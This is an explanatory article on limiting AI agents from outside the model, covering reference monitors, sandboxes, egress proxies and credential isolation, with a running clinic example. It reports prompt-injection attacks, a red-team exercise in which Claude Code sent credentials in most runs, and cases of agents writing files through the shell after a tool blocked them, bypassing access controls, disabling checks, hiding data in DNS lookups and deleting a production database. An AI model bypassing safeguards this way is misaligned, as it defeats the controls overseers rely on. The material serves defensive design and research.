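# Enforcing limits on AI models from outside the model: sandboxes, permission rules and cryptographic attestation

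## What does it mean to enforce limits outside the model?

A language model by itself only produces text. It can send an email or change a file only when programmers connect it to other software that reads the text and acts on it. Enforcing limits outside the model means adding separate software or hardware to that connection, called the enforcement layer, which can block or change a proposed action before it takes effect. The written rules it applies are called the policy. Training a model to behave well, or writing rules into its instructions, influences which actions it tends to propose, while the enforcement layer is designed to apply the policy to those actions however the model behaves.

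### How a model becomes an agent

A model uses tools through a loop. A programmer writes a list of tools, with each tool's name and a description of its arguments, and sends it to the model along with the user's request. The model then outputs either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run one of the tools with particular arguments. In *How tool use works*, Anthropic tells programmers who build on its Claude models that "the model never runs anything on its own." Other software runs the tool with those arguments, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which may output another call. The loop normally stops when the model outputs an answer with no tool call.

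Programmers call the software that runs this loop the harness, and a model running inside one is an agent. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Bolin (2026) notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before returning control to the user.

A clinic might want an agent to remind patients of their appointments. The agent is allowed to read appointment times and send reminders to the patients concerned, but not to see diagnoses or write to anyone else. The harness sends the model an instruction to remind tomorrow's patients, along with two tools, one that lists appointments and one that sends a reminder. The model outputs a call to the listing tool with tomorrow's date, and the harness queries the scheduling database and returns patient numbers and times. The model then outputs a call to the reminder tool with a patient number and a line of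 text, and the harness passes the text to the clinic's messaging service. The model never accesses the database or the phone network directly. Software that the clinic controls carries out every action, so the clinic can add checks to that software.

The clinic needs a limit outside the model because it cannot be sure whose instructions the model will follow. The clinic's rules, the receptionist's request and the contents of the database all reach the model as text. Suppose a stranger types a comment into the booking form that looks like an order from the clinic to send tomorrow's list to another number. The listing tool returns the comment along with the appointment times, and the model may act on it. Text that an agent reads and wrongly treats as instructions is called prompt injection. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term agent hijacking when an attacker plants such text in data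 an agent may read and the agent then takes unintended, harmful actions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes the weakness to the technology itself, which has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. The post compares the model to a "confusable deputy", a program with real authority that an outsider can steer it into misusing.

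### Where the layer can stand

The obvious place to enforce a limit is between the tool call and the tool. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the process formally. Let *s* be the current state of everything the policy depends on, and *t* the tool call that the agent has just issued. The monitor suspends the call and computes the state that would follow, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*). If the policy returns "block" for *s′*, the monitor discards *s′*, stays at *s* and reports the refusal to the agent. Otherwise the tool runs and *s′* becomes the current state. For the clinic, the state might include the list of patients already on today's reminder log. The monitor can then refuse a second message to the same patient, even though each call looks harmless by itself.

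The layer can also sit further out, where data enters and leaves the machine. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor in that position. The argument for placing it there is that it can observe every channel, whichever interface the agent used, while a check at the tool call observes only the actions the agent declares. But a check there has less context to work with. At the tool call, the clinic's layer receives a request to remind patient 4411 about 9.30 on Tuesday, but at the edge of the machine it receives a block of data bound for the messaging company and has to determine which patient the data concerns. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that the position of a check determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can prevent. It also covers systems in between, such as ceLLMate, which intercepts a browser's web requests, and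 AgentBound, which confines the programs that supply tools to an agent.

A system can check both tool calls and effects. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) combines an inner check on tool calls with an outer check on effects. The inner check adds context but is only best effort, while the paper's mathematical guarantee applies to the outer check.

Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers. The tool has usually run by the time the clinic's software receives the response, so the software usually can't block individual uses. The clinic can decline to enable such a tool, but once it enables one, it depends on Anthropic's controls for each use.

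### The reference monitor

The problem of someone with legitimate access and bad intentions is much older than AI. In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force asked how people with different security clearances could share one computer. Its report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), assumed a malicious user who already has a valid account and can run programs, and concluded that the defence had to sit in whatever controls the execution of those programs. The report called for a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use data, a program or a device against a list of what the user may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles that engineers still cite. In *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, a report from the research organisation MITRE, Nibaldi (1979)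 treated all of a system's access control machinery as one thing to specify and verify.

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in current agents. They found a faithful equivalent for 11 and none for 65, and most of the missing mechanisms were protections. They attribute this gap to agent builders treating the model as a cooperative component, whereas operating-system designers assume a running program may be hostile.

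Anderson's report describes the monitor's list as a table, with a row for each party that acts and a column for each thing it might act on. The clinic's table could look like this, where a dash means no access.

| | Appointment times | Diagnoses | Messages to patients with appointments | Messages to anyone else | The policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder agent | read | – | send | – | – |
| Doctor | read, change | read, change | send | send | – |
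| Security administrator | – | – | – | – | read, change |

The dashes follow Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, which denies access unless someone has granted it. A mistake in such a table tends to cause a refusal, which somebody will notice and complain about, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, which can go unnoticed for years.

Anderson required the mechanism that enforces the table to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely. Nibaldi also listed three requirements, as do Li and colleagues. Another later version has four, because it treats being impossible to bypass and running every time as separate requirements.

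*Non-bypassable* means that the clinic's agent can reach the diagnoses and the messaging service only through the monitor. If the agent also has a general-purpose command line that can read a file containing the database password, a careful check on the listing tool protects very little. Li and colleagues found this gap when they tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside its assigned folder even in the most permissive mode, but a shell command could write to the same location. In all five runs with a real model in control, the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

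*Always invoked* means the monitor runs on every call, including retries, calls made while the system is restarting, and calls to tools that the clinic adds next year. Bolin describes partial coverage in Codex, where the sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. Saltzer and Schroeder warn about saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If a patient cancels at noon, a permission that the monitor stored at nine is out of date.

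For the monitor to be *tamper-proof*, the agent must be unable to alter its code, its policy or the records it relies on. The clinic would run the monitor as a separate process and keep the policy where the agent's account cannot write. Not all current products meet this requirement. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents and found that, in their most permissive mode, all three could write to their own settings files. The experiment did not establish that the programs would then adopt the change.

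Designers lose the *evaluable* property most easily. Anderson's cautionary example was GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system that, with its supporting software, had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to test completely. The clinic's table is easier to test. A tester can try a patient with an appointment, a patient without one, a member of staff and an unknown number, and check whether the monitor gives the right answer each time. If the clinic adds a rule that reminders must be tactful, there is no comparable test for it.

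Some papers claim all of these properties for their designs. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor called ARM that acts as the only proxy between the model's software and the tool server. ARM runs in its own process with rules the agent cannot modify, and it applies four layers of checks that engineers can analyse one at a time. The claim of complete coverage assumes that the deployment leaves no other path to the tools. A vendor cannot build that guarantee into the product, because it depends on the installation.

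Anderson's report also acknowledges that a reference monitor can be relied on only if the system has correctly identified its users, the building and communication lines are secure, and the hardware works. A thief who logs in with the clinic administrator's password can rewrite the policy, and the monitor will then enforce the thief's version.

### The trusted computing base and least privilege

The trusted computing base is all the parts whose failure would break the guarantee that the limits hold. For the clinic, it includes the monitor and the policy, the operating system that separates the agent's process from the monitor's, the processor they run on, and the store of credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to the database and the messaging service). It also includes the record that links each patient number to a phone number, which is easy to overlook. If that record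 is wrong, the monitor will approve a message to a stranger.

The list deliberately leaves out the model. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* states its guarantee for a model that is actively adversarial, and places trust instead in a "small, auditable enforcement barrier". The guarantee holds only if software correctly translates every real action into the terms the policy uses, without missing any. That software is therefore also part of the trusted computing base, and it can easily be larger than the rule-checker it feeds. Nibaldi advised builders to leave out every function unrelated to security, and to keep the policy separate from the mechanism so that a hospital and a bank could use the same verified mechanism under different rules.

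Least privilege limits the damage when some part fails. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as giving every program and user only the privileges the job requires. Their paper also describes a case similar to the clinic, in which an airline reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply but cannot print the passenger list. In the clinic, least privilege means that the listing tool returns only times and patient numbers, and that its database credential can read only one table. If the clinic's agent follows the planted comment, it has no diagnoses to send, and the monitor refuses the unknown number. The attacker can still cause harm within the agent's permissions, for instance by getting it to tell a patient the wrong time.

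### Confining, deciding, proving

An enforcement layer can do three jobs, and many products do only one or two of them.

Confinement determines what the agent can reach. The usual tool is a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, networks and system functions a program can use. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that nothing inside a sandbox can leak credentials that never enter it, whether through a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. The clinic would run its agent in a sandbox with no network route to the medical records.

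Confinement, however, is too coarse to control how the agent uses a service it can reach. The agent needs the messaging service to send reminders to patients, but it could use the same service to message a journalist. The reference monitor therefore uses its policy to decide whether to allow each action, based on the recipient, the content and what happened earlier.

The remaining task is to prove to others which limits were in force. A hospital that shares its schedule with the clinic may want better evidence than a written assurance that the monitor was running. Attestation provides a signed statement of which software is running and in what state, and outsiders can verify it. Attestation does not block any actions, and the hospital would still have to check the policy itself, since the clinic could truthfully attest to a policy that lets the agent read every diagnosis there.

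### What counts as outside

A limit is outside the model only if nothing the model outputs can change the rule or the mechanism that applies it, though the decision on a particular call will depend on that call. Rules in the prompt fail this test because they reach the model in the same stream as the text they are supposed to govern. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that, in tests on several models, no such defence worked as a general boundary across them.

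Moving the check into other software is necessary but not sufficient, because that software may still be able to grant exceptions. Anthropic contrasts two of its own products. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the sandbox to each command, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can lead it to run a command outside the sandbox. In the first version of Claude Cowork, an assistant for general office work, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and no component could grant an exception.

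A second model that reviews the agent's actions is a harder case. Li and colleagues tested the model-based reviewers in Claude Code and Codex CLI with malformed replies, dropped connections and similar faults. In all ten combinations the reviewer blocked the action, which is the safe way to fail. But both reviewers read the text of the action they are judging, and the one in Codex also reads the agent's justification for it. The researchers did not try to get either reviewer to approve something harmful, so their doubt rests on argument rather than a demonstrated failure. The doubt still seems fair, because the agent writes much of the text the reviewer bases its decision on, even though it cannot rewrite the reviewer's instructions.

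Human approval has the same weakness. Suppose the clinic lets its receptionist approve the agent's requests to message people who are not on the appointment list. The agent writes those requests, so the ban on messaging people outside the list now depends on how carefully the receptionist reads them. In Anthropic's usage data, people approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission requests.

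## Why not leave the rules to the model itself?

Anthropic counts training, prompts and classifiers (separate models that score text for signs of trouble) as defences that shape what an agent tends to do, whereas a barrier limits what it can do. How much the clinic needs its monitor depends on how often those defences fail and how much damage a failure does.

### How often attacks succeed

In May 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded on about 0.1% of single attempts, and in about 5 to 6% of cases when they had 100 attempts and could adapt as they went. If each of 100 attempts had an independent 0.1% chance, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. An attacker can also send one email to a thousand inboxes that agents summarise, and at a 0.1% success rate, one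 of those agents would obey on average.

Newer models do better on tests of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results on a different Gray Swan benchmark, with 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. They succeeded 9.2% of the time with 15 attempts against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer.

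Both figures come from attacks that people had already collected, and Anthropic warns that a model can resist known attacks and still fail against new ones. So it also tested Fable 5.1 against an automated attacker called Shade, which Gray Swan trained on the same scenarios used in the test. For web browsing, Anthropic used attacks developed against an older Claude model. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded. The added safeguards include classifiers that inspect tool results before the model acts on them and, for browsing, a classifier that can block the model's tool calls.

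| Task | Attempts per scenario | Success without added safeguards | Success with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Web browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 0% |

The stronger coding attacker succeeded at least once in 38 of 40 scenarios without added safeguards, and in 36 of 40 with them. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, since real attackers rarely know the target so well or get 200 tries without anyone noticing. When a classifier suspects a cybersecurity risk, Anthropic's system passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the run without added safeguards, every successful attack was against that older model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and obeyed none of the planted instructions. That is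 impressive evidence for training, but customers use the whole product, including the older model.

In February 2026, Anthropic ran an exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included a request to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, resistance to planted text would not have helped, and defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have worked, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach.

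The figure of 24 out of 25 comes from one prompt in one exercise, so it doesn't estimate a general rate, but the explanation applies to other cases. Training could make a model warier of sending credentials to anyone, but the model could not have known from training that a stranger had written this particular prompt. Anthropic notes that a human contractor would have done the same.

Agents can also cause harm with no attacker involved. In *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), Jha, Triedman and colleagues exposed agents to ordinary errors, such as a missing file. In 64.7% of the runs that met such an error, the agent then did something dangerous, such as getting around access controls. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but has looser safeguards. The model worked around classifiers or broken permission checks, or started other agents with the checks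 turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. The two figures are hard to compare, because Jha and colleagues counted runs that had hit an error, while Anthropic counted single outputs, most of which presumably met no obstacle.

### Asking a person, or another model

A developer who doesn't trust the model to stay within limits can ask the user to approve each risky step. Anthropic reported in May that users approved 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the rate had risen to 97% by August. Most requests are for safe, routine commands that people ought to approve, so neither rate proves that users are careless.

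Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had paid testers work through coding sessions and slipped a dangerous command in among the ordinary permission requests. Hyrax reports in a post on the results that the testers blocked it in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. They caught roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did no worse as sessions went on.

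Anthropic ran this experiment on its own product while arguing for a change to it, but the difference is too large for a favourable setup alone to explain. The classifier still let through 116 dangerous commands. In May, Anthropic had reported that auto mode caught about 83% of "overeager" behaviours, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted. That figure measures a different kind of mistake, so comparing the two results does not show that auto mode improved over the summer.

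People may do better when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through individual requests. This is plausible but unproven, because plans may be wrong more often or leave more room for taste. A sandbox can also reduce the number of decisions. When Anthropic added one to Claude Code and let the agent work freely inside it, permission requests fell by 84%.

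### Matching the rule to the mechanism

Whether a barrier can replace the model's judgment depends on the rule. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, sorts policies by how precisely they can be defined and how firmly they can be enforced. Definitions range from strict ones, often written in a formal language, to fuzzy ones, usually written in ordinary prose. Enforcement ranges from hard, where the mechanism is deterministic and often comes with guarantees, to soft, where a machine-learning model decides and may be wrong. Baracaldo also asks where in the application enforcement happens, such as inside the model or at the server that supplies its tools.

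Some content moderation rules are strict, such as a list of forbidden words, which a simple program can match against text. Others are fuzzy, such as "prevent hateful speech", and need a trained classifier. Baracaldo considers both approaches sound and would combine them in some cases. She sees a middle ground in systems that break a complicated instruction into small steps, check the model's work on each one, and repeat any step that fails.

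She criticizes developers who have a strict rule, and a hard mechanism that could enforce it, but only write the rule into a prompt. She calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. One of her examples is a coding agent that deleted a company's production database after being clearly instructed to change nothing. That rule is exact, and ordinary database permissions can enforce it. If the agent's account had lacked the right to delete, the database would have rejected the command, however the model interpreted its instructions.

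Baracaldo suspects that the practice has spread because a developer can easily type any rule into a prompt, and the model will usually appear to follow it. She objects to counting the prompt as enforcement, but not to using it as guidance. If the clinic tells its agent that it may write only to patients with appointments, the agent will waste fewer calls on messages that the monitor would block.

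She also doubts that the model should count as several layers of defence. She compares it to a doughnut whose hole stands for its random errors and its openness to manipulation. Training makes the hole smaller, but there is still only one doughnut. Asking the same model to check its own actions doesn't add another, because whatever misled it the first time may mislead it again.

The line between strict and fuzzy rules is less clear than some of her examples suggest. She gives "remove SSN and names" as a concrete rule that pattern matching can enforce. That works for US Social Security numbers, which have a fixed format, but names don't have one, and a pattern that removes every "Rose" from the clinic's records will also remove mentions of the flower. Hard enforcement also guarantees only the rule as written. The forbidden-words program will catch every word on its list but miss an insult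 made entirely of ordinary words. A developer who replaces a fuzzy aim with a strict rule still has to check how much of the aim the rule covers.

### What exact checks can't express

Some rules have no useful strict version. Baracaldo's example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, which researchers are still trying to define. One current remedy, activation steering, adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, but nobody can guarantee the result. Honesty is also hard to reduce to a strict rule. The clinic's monitor can check that the time in a reminder matches the schedule, but it has no exact test for whether a message misleads a patient about why the clinic moved an appointment.

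Context complicates even rules about actions. Baracaldo describes an application with one policy that stops an agent from sending email and another that requires a message to an emergency contact when a user may be about to harm themselves. A program can easily rank one policy above the other, but recognising the emergency takes judgment. Hospital record systems have a similar exception, known as breaking the glass, which lets an emergency doctor open the chart of a patient normally under someone else's care. That exception is tolerable largely because a trained person decides when to use it, whereas an agent working alone would have to leave the decision to a model.

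Models are also getting better at this kind of judgment. The Decoder reported that no browser attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 across 129 scenarios in Anthropic's software. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as much less likely than other recent models to act outside the boundaries it is given. If the trend continues, a developer might reasonably ask whether the barrier is still worth its cost and inconvenience.

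External limits are still useful because good test results don't show that a model will resist every attack. No attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 1,100 attempts in the browsing test, but even if those attempts were fully independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%. Scores also depend on the test. The Decoder reported that attacks on Opus 5 in the Gray Swan benchmark had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts. Opus 5's rate was 4.8% in the later results published for Fable 5.1, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and changed some of the test conditions. OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

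A new model does not improve in every respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that it matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the usual production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A clinic that relied on the model's refusals would have to retest them with each release.

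Someone may also change the model on purpose. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed twenty ways of governing AI systems while they run. He found that fine-tuning (training a finished model further) removes the limits built into the model, while controls on the platform around it can survive. He rated none of the twenty as adequate against a state that runs the system itself. The people who operate an external layer can still switch it off.

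The need for judgment therefore limits the case for external enforcement but doesn't defeat it, because exact checks can reduce the harm from a bad judgment even when they can't prevent one. The clinic has no exact test for tact, but its monitor can make sure that any reminder, tactless or not, goes only to a patient with an appointment, and only once. The clinic can also add a second model to review the wording. It would be outside the first model, but its enforcement would still be soft, and it would miss some tactless messages.

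Anthropic combines two soft checks, a classifier that examines what comes into the model and another that examines the actions that go out. It argues that an attacker would have to defeat both independently. How much the second check adds depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Two classifiers that learned from similar examples could well miss the same attacks, whereas a rule that blocks unknown phone numbers doesn't depend on how the request is worded.

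External checks help least when the harm comes from what the model says. Baracaldo cites cases in which conversations with chatbots led people into delusions and endangered their lives or those of others. Those users were allowed to receive every message, so a monitor that checked only recipients and permissions would not have blocked any. Developers have to rely on training, steering and reviewing models to prevent this kind of harm, and accept that these methods will sometimes fail.

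## How does a sandbox limit what a model can reach?

On Linux, as on other operating systems, a program must make a system call to open a file or send data. A system call is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux has roughly 340 system calls, with tens of millions of lines of code behind them, according to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026). A sandbox controls these calls in one of two ways: the kernel blocks some of them, or a second kernel with less access handles them instead. The model usually runs on its provider's servers, so the sandbox holds the software that carries out its tool calls, and sometimes the harness as well.

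### Restricting a process

In the lightest kind of sandbox, the agent's programs run as ordinary processes on the host (the machine the sandbox runs on), and the host's kernel refuses some of their requests. Linux has several separate mechanisms for this.

Seccomp limits which system calls a process can make. A developer attaches a filter to the process, and the kernel checks each call against it. The filter can stop the agent from loading an extension into the kernel or inspecting another program's memory. It cannot allow some files and block others by name, because the kernel does not give it the name of the file being opened. The clinic's agent has to open some files, so seccomp alone cannot keep it away from the diagnoses.

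Landlock lets a developer list the folders that a process may read or write, and the kernel refuses access to the rest. The clinic could give its agent access to a folder of message templates and nothing else on the disk. Newer versions of Landlock also restrict some network connections.

Resource limits cap the memory, processor time and number of processes that a program can use, usually through a Linux feature called cgroups. They stop a runaway agent from freezing the machine, but an agent can still copy every file it can read while staying well within its memory limit.

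*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines the three for agents that run on a developer's own computer. The kernel enforces every rule that the developer can fix in advance. When a decision depends on what a program requests at the time, such as which address to connect to, the kernel pauses the call and hands it to a supervisor outside the sandbox. A hostile program could try to change the address after the supervisor checks it, so the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses that copy to make the connection itself. It refuses any call that it cannot decide on safely.

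Sandlock's supervisor also enforces the memory limit, by adding up the memory a program requests. Wang and Zheng consider this good enough for buggy code, but recommend cgroups against a program that is trying to exhaust the machine. Sandlock enforced the policy in all ten of their tests, such as reading a forbidden file or starting too many processes. The tests show that the rules work as written, but none was a determined attempt to break out.

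Process restrictions slow programs very little. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup time, and a database ran at its normal speed inside it. But the agent still shares the host's kernel. The developers of gVisor, a rival approach, describe such a process as "only one system call away from host compromise", since a bug in any permitted call could give an attacker control of the whole machine. They add that a tight filter has to be tailored to one particular program. A filter loose enough for every program an agent might run permits most of what the kernel offers.

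### Containers

A container packages a program with the files it needs and gives it a private view of the machine. Linux creates this view with namespaces, which come in eight types. The program sees its own processes, file system and network connections, but not the host's. Docker, the best-known container software, adds a default seccomp filter that blocks about 40 to 50 system calls and allows around 300.

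The container shares the host's kernel with every other container on the machine, so a bug in one of those 300 calls can expose all the containers. shayon.dev calls namespaces "visibility walls" for this reason. Developers sometimes run Docker in privileged mode to build a second sandbox inside the container. This mode turns off the seccomp filter and several other protections, so the result can be weaker than an ordinary container. A carefully restricted process may well be safer than a container set up that way.

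Containers are slower than process restrictions. In Wang and Zheng's tests, Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to start a trivial program, and the database ran at about 76% of its normal speed in Docker. A startup delay of a third of a second hardly matters to a web service that runs for weeks, but it adds up for a coding agent, which may start dozens of short commands a minute.

### Containers with their own kernel

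gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the agent and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program. If a program in the sandbox asks for its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in a table and replies without involving the host. If the program needs a file from the host, a separate helper process normally fetches it. gVisor's *Security Model* states that the Sentry never passes a program's system call straight through to the host. It does make calls of its own, about 70 kinds by shayon.dev's count.

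An attacker would therefore have to find a bug in the Sentry and then another in the host's kernel that can be reached through the few calls the Sentry may make. The two kernels share no code, so one bug is unlikely to work against both. The sandbox still shares the processor with the host, and gVisor offers little protection against attacks that infer secrets from the processor's behaviour. gVisor also relies on the host for resource limits and network rules.

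Because the Sentry is a rewrite of Linux, programs cannot use any feature its developers have left out. These missing features now seem to be less of an obstacle for agents than they once were. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, a demonstration on the project's own site, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three agents, a Chrome browser and a model server with graphics processors, all inside gVisor. One agent had full administrator rights in its sandbox but not on the host.

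gVisor does not slow down pure calculation, as gVisor's *Performance Guide* explains, but system calls and file operations take longer. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, measured the cost for nine agents in use at a healthcare technology company. gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and about 20 to 40% to the work of reading files in sequence. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so the added connection time made little difference. The clinic's agent would have a similar workload. An agent that spends its day compiling large programs would notice the slower files much more.

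### Virtual machines

A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel, and the processor keeps the machine's memory separate from the host's. Programs inside make their system calls to the guest kernel, which can reach the host only through a few simulated devices, such as a disk. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel still has to break the software that simulates those devices, or the processor's memory separation, to reach the host.

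Many agent services use microVMs, small virtual machines that leave out most of an ordinary computer's devices so that they start quickly and give attackers less to target. Amazon uses one called Firecracker to run customers' code, and *SideKernel* (2026) lists the agent platforms E2B and Vercel Sandbox among its other users.

The operator has to set aside memory for each virtual machine and start a second kernel. Even so, Wang and Zheng report a start-up time of about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, compared with 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker. gVisor's developers attribute most of a container's start-up time to Docker itself, so these figures don't show that starting a second kernel adds no time. Operators can shorten the wait by saving a virtual machine that has already started and restoring copies of it in milliseconds.

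Separation also causes practical problems. *ClawLess* (2026) points out that a hardware boundary hinders an agent whose task involves the host. Anthropic found that its virtual machine prevented customers' security software from monitoring the programs inside. Administrators had to rely on event logs that they could fetch afterwards.

Most specialists rank virtual machines as the strongest of these methods. gVisor's developers object that a virtual machine is only as safe as the devices and supporting software it exposes. They have an interest in defending their own product, but the objection seems right, if limited. *SideKernel*, which presents a microVM product, concedes that a microVM's advantage over policy-based process restrictions is harder to establish than its advantage over containers. Wang and Zheng, who don't sell virtual machines, still recommend a microVM for running hostile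 code from many customers on one computer.

### Controlling what leaves

Stronger isolation protects the host from the agent, but it doesn't stop the agent from sending the clinic's appointment list to a stranger over an open internet connection. The list is already inside the sandbox because the agent needs it. Egress control restricts what can leave the sandbox over the network and where it can go.

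An agent that only edits files may need no network connection, but the clinic's agent has to reach the messaging company. The usual solution is a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that receives each outgoing connection and compares the destination with a list of approved sites. Maiti gave each type of agent its own list and set the surrounding network to block and log all other connections. Research agents could reach Anthropic, the code-hosting site GitHub and a project tracker, while operations agents could reach Anthropic and two messaging services. Somebody has to keep these lists up to date because the numerical addresses behind a site's name keep changing.

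Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues for restricting file access and network access together. A hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could send out any private key it can read. If its file access were unrestricted instead, it could tamper with software outside the sandbox and use that software to reach the network.

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a stricter sandbox, which runs each job in a Firecracker microVM with no network card. The job can reach the outside only through a few channels to the host. The host looks up website addresses, so the agent cannot hide data in the lookups. An OpenAI research agent used that method in 2026 to get around a network filter. The host refuses connections to private internal addresses, even if they are on the approved list, and it connects to the exact address it checked. A connection to an unlisted site waits up to two minutes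 for a person on the host to approve it. The first version passed all 13 of its end-to-end tests, but it does not yet use the extra confinement that Firecracker provides for its own host process.

An agent may send data it should not to an approved site. Claude Code's standard proxy allows or blocks a connection based on the site name that a program gives, and it does not decrypt the traffic. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation warns that approving a site as broad as GitHub can let data leak. After data left another of its products through an approved site, Anthropic began to treat approval of a site as permission to use every function available there.

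A proxy that decrypts traffic can apply finer rules. Sandlock, for example, can limit an agent to reading certain pages on a site. For encrypted sites, the programs in the sandbox must accept a certificate that lets the proxy decrypt their traffic. The proxy then has access to every password and message that passes through it, which makes it a sensitive part of the trusted computing base.

Sandlock also lets a developer divide a job between sandboxes with different limits. At the clinic, one stage could read booking comments without having network access, and another could send reminders without seeing the comments. Some data usually has to pass from one stage to the next, and Wang and Zheng caution that a hijacked first stage can still control what it passes on.

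### Keeping credentials outside

The clinic's agent also needs a key to log in to the messaging service. A thief who copied the key could use it from anywhere, even long after the clinic had shut the agent down. Maiti found 12 such keys in one agent's command-line settings, and another agent's credentials file was open to every program on its machine.

His remedy was to keep the keys in a second container next to each agent's. The agent sends its request there without a key, and the second container adds the key, forwards the request to the outside service and returns the reply. Ghosh's version gives the agent a placeholder key, so that software that expects a key still works. The host replaces the placeholder with the real key in one designated part of a request, and only for sites that the operator has tied to that key. It blocks the placeholder anywhere else in the traffic it can read,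 and removes the real key from replies. In the web version of Claude Code, a similar proxy checks that the agent is sending its changes to the right branch of a project before attaching the real GitHub credential.

These designs protect the key whatever goes wrong inside the sandbox, because a program that searched all of the sandbox's files and memory would not find it.

The agent can still misuse the account while running, so Maiti's proxy also limits where it can send requests, how many it can send and how much data each can contain. A proxy also doesn't stop the model from receiving secrets in ordinary data, such as a password saved in a document. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool results before they reach the model.

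### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic, NVIDIA and Microsoft have each described publicly how they combine these parts. Because these are the companies' own accounts, they are better evidence of what the companies set out to build than of how well it works.

Anthropic uses a different sandbox for each of three products, depending on what the agent needs to reach and how well its users understand the commands it runs.

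| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent's code runs | Anthropic's servers | The user's computer | A virtual machine on the user's computer |
| Boundary | gVisor container | Operating-system process restrictions | Virtual machine |
| Files it can change | Temporary files | The project folder | Folders shared with the virtual machine |
| Start-up cost | Starting a container | Very little | Starting a full virtual machine |
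| Must users judge commands? | No | Yes, for exceptions | No |

The chat service claude.ai runs code in a temporary container, which keeps no files after the session and has no access to the user's computer. A mistake can therefore do little harm, but the agent cannot work on the user's own files. Anthropic mainly wanted to protect its servers and isolate customers from one another.

Claude Code runs on a programmer's computer. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed one, ran a command or used the network. Users soon paid less attention to the requests, so Anthropic restricted the processes it runs, using Seatbelt on Apple computers and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands can now write in the project folder without approval, but they can reach a site only if someone approves it.

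The 84% fall in permission prompts comes from Anthropic's own use of this sandbox. A badly made sandbox could reduce prompts just as much, so the figure doesn't show how secure this one is. A similar sandbox in the coding tool Cursor cut interruptions by roughly 40%, according to shayon.dev.

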